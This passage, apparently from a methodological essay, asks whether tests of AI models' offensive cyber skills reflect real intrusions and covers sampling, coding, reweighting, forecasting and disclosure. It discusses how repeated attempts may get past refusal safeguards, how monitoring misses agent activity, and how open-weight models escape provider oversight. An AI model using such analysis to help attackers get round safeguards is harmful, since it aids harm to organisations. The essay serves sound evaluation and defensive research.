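The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but the second study did not test it directly. They ran the agent themselves, so the study doesn't show what novices would do if the agent got stuck or asked them to make a decision. The comparison also can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of replacing a chatbot with an agent. An agent built on the August 2025 models might already have solved some tasks that people with a chatbot couldn't, in which case the first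 study understated the risk even at the time.

Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that another model had made earlier on the same target, which saved it time and money. They warn that agents could build on earlier break-ins, as some human attackers do. The earlier progress also gave at least one of the agent's attempts an easier starting point than the human participants had.

The targets had no active defenses, either. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that cover only attacks leave out how AI helps defenders. Adding human defenders, as they recommend, would make tests much more complex and expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

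RAND's retest suggests that scaffolds may matter less now than they did in Palisade's contests, because a widely available agent with simple prompts was enough. The budget for each run may matter more, because the newest models keep improving over very long runs. An evaluator who spends months on a clever scaffold but stops each run early could still get a misleadingly low score.

### The barriers that tests remove

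Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. With the safeguards on, an attacker may be able to use much less of that capability. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker who is refused can try again. If ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 59% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a whole intrusion needs many useful answers. Repeated attempts can also draw attention to an account, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. So we can't tell from the refusal rate alone how many attacks the safeguards would stop.

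Monitoring by victims is another barrier, and its strength varies widely. When AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of their activity as a security event, so an organisation with only that tool would have had no warning. A more advanced system detected some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

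Automated defence might help, although the evidence is limited. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. That range is wide, so the defence might work much better in some settings than in others. Alias Robotics sells security products and developed CAI, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

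These barriers do not all affect an attacker who can choose among many targets equally. Suppose a model always takes over a network once it is inside, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. If the attacker can get into only one organisation in ten, and defenders stop the attack in four out of five of those, the success rate per target falls from 100% to 2%. But with 200 independent targets, the attacker has a 98% chance of taking over at least one.

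Safeguards and account monitoring can do more against such an attacker, because a provider that notices the campaign can stop all the remaining attempts at once. They work only while the attacker depends on a company-hosted model. According to Help Net Security, AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models trail the strongest models by four to six months. This protection may therefore last only that long after a new capability appears.

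## How could representativeness be checked?

Evaluations can err in both directions, so a few striking examples won't settle whether a suite of tests is representative. An independent team could check by classifying a random sample of real incidents and the suite's tasks by the same rules, then comparing the two. This would test what psychologists call content validity, which means that the tasks cover the field the designers want to measure.

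Few benchmark designers choose tasks in a way that makes a good match likely. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 7.0% used purely random sampling to select tasks, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. The review covers all subjects and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so the shares for cyber evaluations may differ.

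### Sampling and coding the incidents

The team should write down the target population, such as "ransomware and data theft at British companies with more than 250 employees in the past year", before it looks at any scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also recommends stating the decision that the score will inform. AISI similarly limits its 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". That is a fair description of the tests, but a defender still has to work out which real attacks resemble them.

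Next, the team needs a list of cases, such as the files of an incident-response company, an insurer or a regulator. It draws perhaps 200 at random, so that memorable cases are no more likely to be chosen than dull ones. Random selection can't make up for cases missing from the list, but the team could draw separate samples from two lists with different gaps to see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of list.

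The coders should be incident responders who don't know how any model scored. A coder who knew that a model had failed at lateral movement might be readier to see lateral movement in an ambiguous report. Two coders read each report separately and record:

- how the attacker first got in
- which ATT&CK techniques the attacker used
- which defences were running, and how quickly anyone responded
- how long a competent expert would need to repeat the attack

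For the Capita attack, coders could take the route, many of the techniques and the 58-hour response from the penalty notice, but they would have to estimate the expert's time. Mandiant's figures for the time between break-in and discovery would be a poor substitute for that estimate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses them only as a proxy for how long attackers pursue a goal, because Mandiant did not collect them for that purpose, and they would be an even worse measure of difficulty.

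Coders also need a "not stated" option. If 30% of reports don't give the route, and 31% of the rest describe attacks that began with an exploit, the true share of attacks that began that way could be anywhere from 22% to 52%.

The same people then code the test tasks. The team could rewrite incidents and tasks as short descriptions in one format and shuffle them, so that coders can't easily tell which are which.

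Before comparing the two sets, the team measures how often its coders agree. Coders sometimes agree by luck, so researchers use a corrected figure called kappa. In the Brennan–Prediger version, if two coders agree on a share *P* of cases and have *q* categories to choose from,

kappa = (*P* − 1/*q*) / (1 − 1/*q*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and random choices give about 0. Bean and colleagues coded 46 of their articles twice and got an average kappa of 0.524. With four categories, that would mean agreeing about 64% of the time. Their questions were about benchmarks, not intrusions, but the figure suggests that expert coders will often disagree until they sharpen their definitions.

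Random errors in classifying incidents and tasks tend to make a test look more representative than it is. If coders assigned a fifth of the incidents and a fifth of the tasks to classes at random, both distributions would move towards an even spread across classes, and the gap between them would shrink by a fifth.

### How far apart are the two mixes?

Suppose the coders put every case into one class, according to the attacker's first way in. A standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in shares:

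distance = ½ Σ |*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ|

As before, *v*ₖ and *w*ₖ are the shares of test tasks and real incidents in class *k*. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. In the earlier example, the test had 80% exploits, 10% credentials and 10% everything else, while Verizon's shares were 31%, 13% and 56%. The distance between them is half of 0.49 + 0.03 + 0.46, or 0.49. To match Verizon's mix, the designers would have to replace 49% of the tasks with tasks from other classes.

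A wrong mix can bias the score by at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the model's highest and lowest success rates across classes. The bias reaches this limit when all the misplaced weight moves from the model's worst class to its best. If success rates range from 20% to 80%, the limit is 0.49 × 0.6, or about 29 percentage points. If they range from 85% to 95%, it is about 5 points. Tasks that are too easy for their class can add error beyond this limit.

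Using a different incident record makes little difference. Mandiant's shares in the same classes are 32%, 9% and 59%, and the test is again 0.49 away, while Verizon and Mandiant are only 0.04 apart. The two records look so similar partly because the classes are coarse. Separating phishing and pretexting from "everything else" raises the distance between the records to 0.14. Requiring a test to match either record more closely than the records match each other would be unreasonable.

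Finer classes also require larger samples. With Verizon's three-class mix, the typical distance between a random sample of 200 incidents and its population is about 0.04 through chance alone. With 48 equally common classes, it is about 0.19. A team should calculate this chance distance before blaming a test's designers for a gap.

But coarse classes can hide a mismatch if the fields are only compared one at a time. Suppose half of real intrusions use exploits and half use credentials, and half of each kind meet an active security team. A test could use exploits only on undefended networks and credentials only on defended ones. The test would match the real shares of routes and of defences, but its distance from real intrusions over the four combinations would be 0.5. A check should therefore compare each field separately and also a few combinations likely to affect difficulty, such as route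 with defences.

### Reweighting and untested attacks

If the test has tasks in every class but in the wrong proportions, the team can correct the score without running new tests. It averages the model's success rates across the classes, weighting each class by its share of incidents. In the same example, this lowers the test's score from 70% to 41%.

The corrected score is less precise because some classes contain few tasks. In a suite of 100 tasks, "everything else" has only ten but now carries 56% of the weight, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 15.

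Reweighting the results can't correct for kinds of attack that no test covers. Suppose the tests cover kinds of attack that make up 60% of incidents, and the model succeeds at 70% of these. They contribute 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percentage points, to the overall success rate. The untested 40% could contribute anything from 0 to 40 points, so the overall rate lies between 42% and 82%. Running the existing tasks more often would not narrow this range, because its width equals the untested share.

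An evaluator can narrow the range only by testing the missing attacks or by assuming something about them. For example, assuming that the model does no better on untested attacks than on tested ones lowers the upper limit to 70%. That would be wrong if the untested attacks were the easy ones, such as trying leaked passwords, so the evaluator should publish the range both with and without the assumption.

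Classes with no tests are a known problem in AI testing generally. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Models' tendency to invent facts accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while self-replication and evading human oversight had none.

### Why matching labels are not enough

Even if the distance were zero, the test tasks could be easier than real attacks. The label "exploit public-facing application" covers both ten minutes' work against a neglected server and months of work against a well-defended one, so coders also record defences and expert time.

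However, how hard a task is for people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes an analysis of 22 models on difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The link was closer in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of ordinary computer work. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for AI agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take people less than half an hour. These are not hacking tasks, but GPT-6 Astra scored better on FrontierCyber's Hard tasks than on its Medium ones, which suggests that cyber evaluators have a similar problem.

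Few tasks have measured expert times, either. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that used ten security professionals. According to *Think Fast* (2026), that study's data include measured times for only 36 of the 127 tasks in one benchmark, and each of those 36 takes experts six minutes at most. Timing experts on a 20-hour network attack would cost far more per task.

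As well as expert time, coders could record the features that Irregular uses to predict difficulty in FrontierCyber. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* lists several, including how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already searched the product for flaws, how many steps a working attack needs, and how strong the defences are. Irregular later compares its predictions with the models' results, which at least shows when the predictions were poor.

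The most direct comparison would be to rebuild the victims' networks and defences for perhaps ten incidents, picked at random from the team's coded sample. The team would then run the same models on these reconstructions and on test tasks of the same class. If a model succeeded at 80% of the test tasks but only 40% of the reconstructions, the test tasks would probably be too easy.

Irregular does part of this for CyScenarioBench. It analyses real incidents, extracts the decisions attackers made and the constraints they faced, and builds new environments around them, including simulated employees, some warier than others. But Irregular gives no rule for choosing the incidents in its account of the method, so outsiders can't tell whether they are typical. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce the people and defences of a real organisation.

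### Predicting results on unseen networks

Another way to check a test is to measure how well its scores predict performance on other tasks, which psychologists call predictive validity. An evaluator would use a model's existing scores to forecast how it will do on networks it has never seen, and publish the forecasts before running the tests.

Scores on one kind of test can be a poor guide to scores on another. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) reported success rates of about 70% on tests of security knowledge but 20–40% in contests where agents had to attack other systems while defending their own. They call the link between benchmark scores and real security work an open challenge.

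*Agent psychometrics* (2026) shows how a proper prediction test might work, using coding agents. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty and converts the gap between them into a chance of success. The paper fits this method to three benchmarks, tests how well it predicts results on a fourth, and compares it with a baseline that always predicts a model's past success rate. A cyber version could learn from puzzles and older ranges and predict results on a new range. If it couldn't beat the baseline, the evaluators' coding of difficulty would not have improved the predictions.

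Forecasts for each network are more informative than a forecast of the average. Suppose a model beats six of 12 unseen networks. A forecaster who gave each network a 50% chance of being beaten would have an average squared error of 0.25. One who gave 80% to the six it beat and 20% to the others would have an error of 0.04. Both would have predicted the right average, but a company worried about its own network needs the second kind of forecast.

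NIST makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy across the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions while the evidence is too weak to rank them on the wider set. But because the wider set contains only questions similar to those in the benchmark, the margin of error for it doesn't cover kinds of attack that the designers left out.

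Evaluators can also compare how a cyber evaluation ranks models with how other tests rank them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks and finds that one benchmark designed to measure bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. If a cyber range ranked models exactly as general coding tests do, its scores might mostly reflect general ability, and they would be weak evidence about skills specific to intrusions.

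### Comparing forecasts with later incidents

An evaluator could test a risk estimate against harm to real organisations, the outcome that matters most, by publishing a forecast when a model comes out and later comparing it with incident records. The forecast might be the number of breaches through newly published flaws in the following year.

A forecast of this kind needs an account of how a model's ability turns into harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that no cyber benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as autonomous ransomware attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to build such links for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In simplified form, their estimate for each kind is:

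yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divide it into ATT&CK tactics and assume that the attacker must succeed at every tactic included. They first use incident data and expert review to estimate the numbers for a world without useful AI. They then estimate how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Nine security experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed and revised them. Language models playing the role of experts made the estimates for the other kinds of attack. A simulation then combined the estimates into a range for the total.

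With the AI models of the time, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their results support that caution. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The estimated risk from state espionage fell, but this looks like an artefact of the method. It fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

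The choice of benchmarks is another weakness. Neither includes social engineering, so the estimates for phishing extrapolate from hacking puzzles and software flaws. Murray and colleagues rank Cybench tasks by the fastest human team's time, which they call a noisy measure, since a tedious task can take hours without being hard. They also selected attacks partly because they expected AI to help with them, much as Google DeepMind did for its framework. (They list cross-site scripting, which means planting hostile code in a web page, as one of Google's seven attack types. It is probably the type that Google's own descriptions leave out.)

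The formula is still useful because it shows how a forecast could be right by accident. Incident records count only successful attacks, so a forecaster who missed both a doubling of attempts and a halving of the success rate would appear right.

Slow adoption, safeguards and patching can also hide a model's real effect. Suppose a new model would double successful intrusions from 1,000 to 2,000 a year if every attacker used it. In the first year only 30% of attackers try it, which would bring the total to 1,300. Safeguards stop a third of those attackers from getting useful help, so the total is 1,200. Defenders also patch faster, perhaps because the test results alarmed them, and prevent a sixth of all intrusions. That brings the total back to 1,000, so the estimate of the model's capability seems wrong even though it was correct.

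Other events can also easily hide the effect, as the closure of a web-address supplier probably did in the phishing figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda examined. Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions, including any use of AI, out of their calculations because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Their estimates therefore assume that defences stay the same, so they can't be tested directly against counts of real incidents, which also reflect changes in defences.

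More specific forecasts would reduce these problems. An evaluator could compare attacks the model should make easier with attacks it should not affect. Suppose breaches through newly published flaws rise by 50%, while breaches through stolen passwords rise by 20%. Better reporting would probably raise both, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. But faster patching would reduce only breaches through published flaws, which could hide part of the model's effect. If attackers switched from stolen passwords to exploiting new flaws, the effect would look larger than it is. Evaluators would also need to track patching speed, refusal rates and adoption, and to say in advance how each should change the forecast.

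### Confidential cases, leaked tasks and cost

The most useful incident data are private. Murray and colleagues found little public information on how often each step of an attack succeeds against different kinds of defender. One reason may be that victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. A response company could have its own staff classify its incident files and publish only the totals, while an outside auditor checks a random subset in confidence. The company might have to merge small classes so that nobody could identify a victim.

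Test designers, by contrast, keep secrets to stop answers from leaking. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), researchers checked for leaks by giving models questions from a public security benchmark without the tools needed to investigate them. Some models still recovered a substantial share of the answers. Agents can also look answers up. NIST found that its instructions for Cybench had not forbidden models to search the internet for solutions. Its cyber tests now let agents install software and visit only approved sites. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, but it begins with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

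Secret tasks are difficult for outsiders to classify. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset. This would help if the designers chose the subset at random rather than picking their most realistic tasks. Suppose they release a random 20 of 100 tasks, and none involves lateral movement. Outsiders could then be 95% confident that no more than 12 of the 100 tasks involve it.

Live targets change even if nobody leaks anything. The real products used in FrontierCyber get updated, and their secret flaws become public. Help Net Security reports that Irregular ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot and compares scores only within that snapshot. A check of representativeness also needs a date, because attackers' habits change.

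Coding is fairly cheap. If two coders each spend three hours per report on 200 reports, the work takes 1,200 hours. That comes to $72,000 at $60 an hour, the cost of professionals in the university trial of ARTEMIS. Rebuilding networks is much more expensive, since Zero Energy alone took five months. Running the tests can also be expensive. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

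An evaluator with little money should usually spend it on the classes of attack that have no tasks yet. In the example where 40% of attacks are untested, ten tasks that fairly represented those attacks would narrow that part of the uncertainty from 40 percentage points to about 25 or less. Adding a hundred tasks of the kinds already tested would not reduce it.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

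Europe already requires some disclosure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results hold in real conditions, according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU.

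ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, asks evaluators to state at least the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, adds that developers often fail to give the human results that readers need for comparison. For outsiders to check how representative a cyber evaluation is, its report should include:

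- the target population and the decision that the score will inform
- the source of the tasks, the rule for choosing them, and the reasons for dropping any
- the share of tasks in each class, next to the share of incidents, with empty classes marked
- the model's success rate in each class
- where each attack starts and stops, and what hints the model receives
- which defences are running, and whether anyone responds to alerts
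- the model version, safeguards, scaffold, internet access and budget
- the number of attempts, the success rate per attempt, and every failed or abandoned test
- results for human experts on the same tasks, where they exist
- checks for leaked answers and unintended shortcuts
- the margin of error across different tasks or networks, as well as across repeated runs
- conflicts of interest, and what the evaluators have withheld and why

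Benchmark results are often reported without a margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which has a 95% range of 74% to 89%. Another model that answered 87 correctly might be no better.

Evaluators can't safely publish everything on the list in full detail, because a precise account of a successful attack could help a criminal. ISED suggests giving sensitive material to trusted bodies and publishing a general description. But success rates by class reveal no attack methods, and evaluators can calculate them from results they already have. A hospital and a bank face different mixes of attack, and with these rates each can weight the same test results to match its own mix.
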